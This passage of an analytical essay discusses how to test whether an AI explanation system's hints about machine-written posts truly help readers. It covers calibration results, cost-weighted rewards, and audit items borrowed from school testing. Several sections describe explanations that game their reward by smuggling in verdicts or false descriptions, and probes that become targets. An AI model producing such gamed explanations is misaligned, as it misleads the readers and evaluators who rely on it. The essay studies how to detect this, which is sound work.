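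$$\beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(z)}$$

where *z* is the paragraph and the two π's are its probabilities under the model now in training and under the model from the first stage. A paragraph that has become ten times as likely loses 2.3β. Training can therefore adopt unusual wording only if the gain in reward is large enough to pay for it.

Band and colleagues compared the forecast-trained model with a version of Llama trained by reinforcement learning to state correct facts. They measured calibration error by grouping forecasts of similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. All the training questions were trivia questions from TriviaQA. Each pair of figures in the table gives the fact-trained model's result first.

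| Test | Reader | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | People | 59.6% → 60.1% | 40 → 12 points |
| Trivia, as in training | Simulated | 63.3% → 64.7% | 37 → 11 points |
| Jeopardy quiz questions | Simulated | 64.1% → 65.7% | 36 → 9 points |
| Science exam questions | Simulated | 56.1% → 56.9% | 44 → 21 points |
| Biomedical questions | Simulated | 38.0% → 38.9% | 62 → 34 points |
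| Claims in biographies | Simulated | 39.9% → 46.8% | 60 → 27 points |

The first stage accounted for much of the improvement. Reinforcement learning on forecasts then reduced the error by another 6 points on trivia, 7 on Jeopardy, 10 on the science questions, 5 on the biomedical questions and 4 on the biographies. This further reduction came from the outcome-grounded reward, and it extended to subjects and a writing task that the model had not trained on.

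But the remaining error was three times as large on biomedical questions as on trivia. The biomedical forecasts were right 39% of the time, and their stated percentages were off by 34 points on average, almost certainly because they were too confident. A doctor who relied on those percentages would not do well, though better than with a model that expressed no doubt.

People took part only in the trivia test and were told to ignore what they already knew. Their results were close to the simulated reader's, which makes the other rows more believable, but no test changed both the reader and the subject. Even on trivia, it is unclear how much the second stage helped people. Their calibration error fell from 16 to 12 points, but the margins of error overlap slightly. LACIE, the listener-trained model, also carried over from trivia to questions about misconceptions, but its test with people also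 used trivia.

### Does a stated probability travel better than a cue?

One advantage of a probability is that people with different stakes can use the same one. If a post has a 24% chance of being machine-written, a moderator deciding whether to post a reminder of the rules might act, but one deciding whether to ban the author should not. With only a hint about balanced disclaimers, both would have to guess how strong the evidence is.

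A system can also correct a probability for a new mix of posts. If it gives a post an 86% chance of being machine-written when half the posts are, it can multiply the odds by 1/19 and give 24% on a forum where the share is 5%. This requires an estimate of the share, and it works only if the machine-written posts are of the same kind as before. A similar correction to a cue requires first measuring how often the cue appears in each kind of post.

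However, a reader can't check a figure like 86%, whereas they can look up a quoted phrase in the post and decide that it is ordinary. If a new writing model fools the system, its percentages will be wrong and will mislead readers who trust them. As Vodrahalli and colleagues' exaggerated display shows, people also don't take percentages at face value, so training on what they decide, rather than on forecasts, may push the numbers away from the truth.

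Neither Band and colleagues nor Shu and colleagues compared giving readers probabilities with giving them reasons they can check. The evidence favours probabilities when the system's knowledge still applies but the mix of cases, or how much each mistake matters, has changed. Reasons that readers can check are more useful when the cases themselves are new, and a developer could provide both.

### Fixes in training

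The easiest fix is to reweight the cases. If half the training posts are machine-written but only 5% of the forum's posts are, each machine-written post gets a weight of 0.1 and each human-written one a weight of 1.9. Uneven weights make the score noisier, so 1,000 posts provide about as much precision as 550 equally weighted ones. Collecting posts at the natural 5% and weighting them up to an even split would leave the equivalent of only 190, so it is better to collect an even mix and reweight it afterwards.

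Reweighting changes how much each decision counts but not how people made it. The volunteers who saw an even mix flagged posts as people do when half are machine-written, and no weight can make them as reluctant to flag a post as a moderator who rarely sees a machine-written one. To capture that reluctance, the developer has to let some recipients decide in other mixes. This takes many decisions when one answer is rare. Volunteers in the final Reddit experiment judged about eleven posts each, so if only 5% of posts were machine-written, more than half of the volunteers would see none. Collecting 1,000 decisions on machine-written posts would take 20,000 decisions in total, nearly as many as Shu and colleagues gathered in four months.

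A cheaper plan is to run sessions at a few moderate mixes, such as 50%, 30% and 15%, and fit a recipient simulator that takes the mix as an input. The simulator could then estimate how recipients behave at 5%, though a developer should check this with a small real sample. The explanation model also needs the mix as an input. Without it, the model will learn a compromise between the mixes, since the same post needs opposite hints at 50% and at 5%. The same approach works for the AI's error rate if some recipients work with a reliable AI and others with a poor one.

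Matching the training mix to the real one is not enough if the reward counts every mistake equally. If 5% of posts are machine-written, "machine" is the better answer only for a post that would look more than 95% likely to be machine-written in an even mix. Training would therefore favour explanations that steer nearly every reader towards "human", and the score would be close to 95% while readers caught almost no machine-written posts. The developer also has to decide how heavily to count each kind of mistake. The table takes 1,000 posts, 50 of them machine-written, and counts each false accusation as 1.

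| Cost of missing a machine-written post | Always answer "human" | Follow HD-RL's hints | Always answer "machine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 337 | 950 |
| 5 | 250 | 416 | 950 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 710 | 950 |
| 40 | 2,000 | 1,103 | 950 |

The hints are the best choice when a miss is between about 10 and 32 times as bad as a false accusation. If readers behave the same way, the mix and the relative badness of the two errors affect the reward only through their product. An even split with equally bad errors therefore gives the same reward as a 5% share in which a miss is 19 times as bad. Shu and colleagues' reward implies that ratio for such a forum, but many moderators would consider a false accusation worse than a miss.

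Developers often won't know the costs in advance, and they will differ between users. One option is to average over many possible costs, which is what the logarithmic score on forecasts does. Suppose a reader flags a post when its probability *q* of being machine-written exceeds a threshold *t*, where a miss costs 1 − *t* and a false accusation costs *t*. If the post is machine-written, the reader pays only at thresholds above *q*. Averaging over thresholds with weight 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)) gives

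$$\int_q^1 \frac{1-t}{t(1-t)}\,dt = -\log q$$

which is the logarithmic penalty. Training on forecasts thus prepares explanations for a whole range of stakes, provided that readers can turn a probability into a sensible decision. Where they can't, the developer has to ask the people who will bear the mistakes what each one costs, and score their decisions accordingly.

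## Which probes would expose an explanation that only fits its test?

Reweighting cases and training on forecasts prevent some failures, but the developer still has to find the rest. An out-of-distribution probe is a test on people or cases chosen to differ from those used in training. Such a probe is most useful when it changes one thing at a time, because a fall in accuracy then has one likely cause. The training score uses stand-ins for the real goal in its recipient pool, test items and decision distribution, so a test plan needs probes for all three. The plan should also check whether an explanation does more than pass on the AI's answer.

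The table sets out a proposal for such a plan. Shu and colleagues ran only the fourth test, with new people and new items.

| What is changed | What a drop would mean | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| New people from the same source, old items | The explanations fitted the particular readers | Recruitment only |
| People from another group, such as moderators, old items | The explanations rely on habits that the first group shares | Access to the other group, and usually payment |
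| Old people, new items made the same way | The explanations fitted the particular items, though practice can hide the drop | New items, and people willing to come back |
| New people and new items from the same sources | The training score contained overfitting of some kind | Recruitment and new items |
| Items from a new source or generator | The explanations rely on how the first team made its items | A second way of making items with known answers |
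| Items on which a likely cue points the wrong way | Readers follow the cue without checking the case | Someone has to guess the cue, then write and check each item by hand |
| A different mix of right answers | The explanations push people towards one answer | Many more decisions if one answer is rare |
| No explanation on later items, straight away | The explanations supplied answers and taught little | A few more minutes per person |
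| No explanation on later items, a week later | People learned something but forgot it | Contact details, and people who drop out |
| A control group that sees only the AI's answer | No drop to look for: if this group does as well, the explanation may add nothing to the answer | One more group |

A developer can test new people and new items together first. If accuracy holds, overfitting is small and there is little reason to test them separately. If accuracy falls, separate tests show which of the two caused the fall.

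### Why one probe is not enough

The speaker network that Wang and colleagues trained with a large vocabulary did well on new games with its own listener but hardly better than guessing with a new listener. Testing it only on new items with the same listener would have missed this failure.

The opposite happened in Kentucky's schools, where reading gains carried over to each new class of fourth-graders but did not appear on NAEP. Testing new pupils on the same kind of questions could never have revealed this.

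An explanation that hints at the answer can pass both tests and fail only when the hint is removed or the AI is wrong. Changes can also do harm only in combination. Suppose a hint points out typing errors as a sign of a human author. It may work well for moderators judging GPT-5.4's posts, which have few errors, and for volunteers judging a new model's posts if these have few errors too. But it would mislead moderators who meet a model that makes errors on request. Eight changes make 28 pairs, which is too many to test, so a developer should test the pairs most likely to occur together in real use.

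### Audit items in school tests

*Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026), a handbook chapter on accountability testing, treats validity evidence from low-stakes testing as inadequate once schools are held accountable for the results. Similarly, evidence that a test of explanations worked well before anyone trained on it is inadequate once someone does.

A second test such as NAEP is an imperfect check on inflated scores, because it may cover different material, be given only every few years, or matter so little that pupils don't try. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, proposed building the check into the official test by mixing ordinary questions with audit items, which test the same subject but avoid the patterns that teachers can coach.

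To write an audit item, the designer first decides what the score is supposed to show, then compares several years of test papers to find what keeps recurring or never appears. Test-preparation books help, because their writers have already done this search. One book for tenth-graders in Massachusetts noted that questions on Pythagoras's theorem usually have whole-number answers, and advised pupils to use the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A pupil can then find the missing side of a triangle without knowing the theorem. Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, suggest auditing for this with a question that allows a calculator and whose answer is not a whole number.

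This is a style audit item because it changes an incidental feature. A content audit item covers part of the subject that the ordinary questions leave out. Both kinds are possible for explanations. If every wrong maths solution in the test is vague, a style audit item would be a wrong solution in crisp, confident wording. A content audit item might be a solution with a kind of mistake the test never included, such as an answer in the wrong units.

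Audit items may be harder than ordinary ones for reasons unrelated to coaching, so the gap between them is not yet a measure of inflation. Koretz and Béguin's simplest design includes both kinds in the test's first year, before anyone has had time to coach, and uses that year's gap as the benchmark. If *O* is the accuracy on ordinary items and *A* the accuracy on audit items, the estimate is

$$\text{inflation} = (O_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{after}}) - (O_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{before}})$$

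For explanations, "before" and "after" would mean before and after training. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that readers are right on 52% of ordinary items and 48% of audit items with the untrained model's hints, and on 66% and 52% with the trained model's. The gap has grown from 4 points to 14, so 10 of the 14 points gained on ordinary items did not carry over to the audit items, and 4 did. Koretz and Béguin accept that a programme with distorted scores can still do good overall, and the same is true of a training run.

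The weakness of the first-year design is that nobody knows yet which patterns the test will fall into or which of them teachers will exploit. If designers wait a few years, they can target the tricks teachers actually use, but by then the benchmark is gone. They can't recover it from the few questions repeated to compare one year with the next, because teachers may have coached students on those too. Koretz and Béguin propose comparing schools, assuming that the gap is wider where there has been more coaching. An earlier Kentucky study compared schools on new and reused questions. In three of four mathematics comparisons, the new questions were somewhat harder, relative to the reused ones, in schools whose scores had risen more. There was no such pattern in reading.

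A developer who keeps a copy of the untrained model can have it write hints for any audit item at any time, whereas nobody can rerun the first year of a school test. The developer can therefore wait to see what training has produced, design audit items to probe it, and still have the untrained model's hints as a benchmark.

### What the New York trials found

Koretz and colleagues tested whether audit items would detect score inflation on New York State's mathematics tests in grades 4, 7 and 8, where they already knew that scores were inflated. In the first three years of the eighth-grade test, its average had risen nearly seven times as much as the state's NAEP average did over the four years around that period. In one trial they placed audit items in a separate field test, and in another they placed up to four per pupil in the official test. In the third they used questions that the state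 had added on topics it had never tested before.

The researchers had no first-year benchmark, so they asked whether the gap was wider for pupils under more pressure. These pupils had fallen up to three points short of "proficient" the year before, and schools tend to concentrate their preparation on them. Seven grade 4 samples gave measurements reliable enough to analyse. The gap was wider for these pupils in all seven, and the difference was statistically significant in six (*p* < 0.001).

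The other grades gave weaker results. On most seventh-grade forms the audit items were hardly more difficult than ordinary ones, which suggests that they did not work as audits. The researchers had changed little except the predictable feature, so that nothing else would explain a gap, and they acknowledge that this risked too little novelty. Several eighth-grade items worked so badly in the first trial that the researchers replaced them. In the third trial, one grade's audit failed, apparently because the state had made its ordinary questions less predictable, which left little predictability for the audit items to remove. The measurements were also noisy because each pupil received so few audit items.

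An audit that finds no gap can therefore mean that the scores are sound or that the audit items are too much like the rest. A developer can check which is true by giving readers an explanation known to rely on the cue, such as a hand-written rule that vague solutions are wrong. If these readers do as well on the audit items as on the ordinary ones, the audit items can't detect the fault, so a pass by the trained model isn't evidence that its scores are sound.

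### Applying the plan to HD-RL

Shu and colleagues' final experiment left open whether HD-RL's hints would help with posts other than those GPT-5.4 wrote from short summaries, and whether a word like "balanced" describes the post or signals a verdict.

Researchers could study part of the second question with existing decisions. Suppose HD-RL's hints only passed on a verdict, one as accurate as the Qwen copy trained to judge posts itself (85.7%), and readers either followed it or guessed. They would need to follow it only 38% of the time to reach HD-RL's 63.7% accuracy. On the roughly 97 of 678 posts where the verdict was wrong, they would be right only 31% of the time. Shu and colleagues have released their data and trained model, so other researchers could examine the roughly 360 decisions that HD-RL's readers made on those posts and compare them with decisions by readers of the other hints.

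A low figure would show that readers repeat the model's mistakes, but honest hints can also cause this. For example, a true remark about awkward grammar is misleading if a machine wrote the post. The copy of the model that judges posts may also disagree with the copy that writes hints. Telling these possibilities apart requires a new experiment with five sets of posts.

1. **Training posts** are a sample of the 1,130 on which the explanation model trained.
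2. **Ordinary posts** are the 678 from the final experiment.
3. **New-writer posts** keep the human-written half of the ordinary set, but another company's model writes the counterparts from the same summaries and with the same prompt.
4. **Full-source posts** also keep the human-written half, but GPT-5.4 writes the counterparts from the whole post, so that personal details survive.
5. **Reversed posts** are human-written ones that are tidy and general, and machine-written ones with grammatical slips and specific details. The human-written posts must date from before ChatGPT, or nobody could be sure who wrote them.

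Shu and colleagues' lists of words that suggest machine or human writing are a good start for deciding which cues to reverse. Em dashes are another candidate. An expert example in their prompt for the first-round hints gives em dashes as a sign of machine writing, but their prompt for the machine-written posts told GPT-5.4 not to overuse them. A writer without that instruction would probably use more of them.

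Volunteers would be randomly assigned to get no hints, hints from the original Qwen, or hints from HD-RL, and all three groups would judge posts from all five sets. Two more groups would judge only ordinary posts. One would see only Qwen's verdict, and the other would see HD-RL's hints with the describing words swapped, so that "carefully balanced disclaimers" becomes "awkwardly worded disclaimers" but the quoted phrase stays the same. Before the experiment, separate checkers who don't know its purpose would confirm that the new words don't fit the phrases.

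The main comparison is whether HD-RL's advantage over the other groups changes from one set of posts to another. Shu and colleagues' statistical model extends easily to this:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{correct}) = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{group}} + \beta_{\text{set}} + \beta_{\text{group}\times\text{set}} + u_{\text{person}} + u_{\text{post}} + v_{\text{post},\,\text{group}}$$

The logit is the log-odds of a correct answer. The set term absorbs any difference in difficulty that affects everyone, and the group-by-set term measures how much of HD-RL's advantage is lost. The two *u* terms, from the original model, allow for better readers and easier posts. The new *v* term lets a group's hints help more on some posts than on others. Without it, the analysis would overstate how certain it is that the result applies to new posts. The original terms for practice and for the difference between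 human-written and machine-written posts should stay, since HD-RL's lead came mostly from the machine-written posts.

The experiment has 17 combinations of group and set. With 1,500 decisions in each, it would need 25,500 decisions, or nearly five months at the pace of the first round. If half the decisions in each combination were on machine-written posts, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point drop in HD-RL's advantage on those posts. The chance is somewhat lower in practice because one person's decisions are related.

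Testing unassisted transfer needs a separate panel, because the site's volunteers were anonymous and most judged too few posts. Panel members would agree to judge, say, 20 posts, one group with HD-RL's hints and the other without, and see the right answer after each post. Both groups would then judge ten more posts without hints or answers, and another ten a week later. Since both groups would have had the same practice, any lead for the group with hints would come from what the hints taught. With 150 people in each group, the test could at best detect a lead of about five points.

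### Gaming or honest specialisation

A hint counts as gaming if it would have the same effect whether or not its description of the post is true. It counts as specialised if the description is true and useful, but only for posts like those in training. A guide to spotting GPT-5.4's habits would be specialised, but anyone who has to judge GPT-5.4's posts could use it. Before collecting any data, the developer should write down which results would indicate gaming and which would indicate specialisation.

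| Test | Honest specialisation | Gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Describing words exchanged | Readers notice that the words don't fit, and accuracy falls to about the level without hints | Readers follow the words, and accuracy falls well below that level |
| Reversed posts | The hints change, and their descriptions still fit | The hints use the usual words, though checkers find that they don't fit |
| New-writer and full-source posts | The advantage shrinks or disappears | The advantage may hold if Qwen still recognises the posts |
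| Hints removed, ordinary posts | Readers keep part of their lead | Readers do no better than people who practised without hints |

The new-writer result alone can't settle the matter. Hints that secretly convey a verdict could do better on it than hints that don't, because they work wherever Qwen's answer is right. If people are less accurate with hints than without them, that is a reason not to use the system on those posts, whatever the cause. Hints with no hidden verdict can also lower accuracy, because they can be wrong about an unfamiliar writer.

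Exchanging the words might show that readers follow false descriptions as readily as true ones, while the checkers find that HD-RL's own descriptions fit the posts. In that case the hints would not yet have misled anyone about the text. But because the reward ignores whether descriptions are true, a longer run could produce false ones without lowering the reward.

### When the new cases are harder

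Accuracy may fall on new posts because they are harder, as Recht and colleagues concluded about their new ImageNet pictures, and not because of the explanations. The group without hints and the group with the original Qwen's hints therefore have to judge the same new posts. If both groups lose as much accuracy as HD-RL's readers, the posts are harder and HD-RL's advantage is intact.

The baseline doesn't completely remove the problem, because the size of an advantage depends on the scale. Suppose hints raise accuracy from 50% to 60% on ordinary posts and from 80% to 88% on new, easier ones. The advantage shrinks from ten percentage points to eight, but on the logit scale it grows from 0.41 to 0.61. A developer should choose the scale in advance and be wary of any conclusion that holds on only one scale.

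Some posts may also contain little that any hint could point to. To check this, experts who know the right answers could write hints for a sample of the new posts. If these hints also help less than expert hints do on ordinary posts, a smaller advantage for HD-RL is not evidence of gaming.

### When the probes become targets

A developer who finds that readers fail on reversed posts will want to add such posts to the training set. This is often the right repair, but the explanations can then be trained to fit those posts too, so the developer needs new ones for the next check. Even a probe used only to decide which model to release becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a faulty model has a 10% chance of passing by luck, a developer who submits ten faulty versions has a 65% chance that at least one passes.

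Koretz and Béguin consider making the whole test unpredictable, so that there would be no separate audit to protect. They think this is impractical because it would take too many new questions and make results hard to compare across years. One of their designs instead prepares three blocks of audit items in the first year and uses one in each later year, so that no block appears often enough to be worth coaching students on.

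They also see a political obstacle, because everyone in a school system benefits from larger gains and an audit can only confirm or reduce them. They conclude that audits will require a change of policy or a party with no stake in the scores. An AI company that sells explanations is in much the same position. An outside body could write the probes, recruit the readers and tell the developer only whether a model passed. It should limit submissions and publish how many there were, since a pass on the tenth attempt is weaker evidence than a pass on the first.

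A bare "fail" does little to help the developer make repairs. The outside body can release each set of probes once it stops using them, so that developers can train on the old set while the new one stays secret.

### Shifts nobody listed

No plan can include every change that users will meet, so a pass covers only the changes that someone tested. Developers can find more changes to test by looking at what training produced. For HD-RL, they would count which words in the trained hints go with which verdict, then write reversed posts that target the most common ones. People outside the team should write some of these posts, because the team that made the original items may not notice its own habits.

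Checks can also continue after release. A forum operator could slip posts of known authorship into the moderators' queue, including some from the newest writing models, and track how often moderators judge them correctly with the hints. If accuracy on posts from the newest models drops to the level of moderators working without hints, the hints no longer help with those posts, and the operator has found a shift that nobody planned for.

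The outside body can keep secret both the test items and the kinds of change it tests. Koretz and Béguin hope audit items will discourage narrow coaching as well as detect it, since teachers gain less from drilling a pattern that some questions won't follow. A training run responds only to its reward, so secrecy can discourage narrow fitting only through its effect on the developer. A developer who can't prepare for a particular probe has more reason to vary the people, items and conditions used in training.
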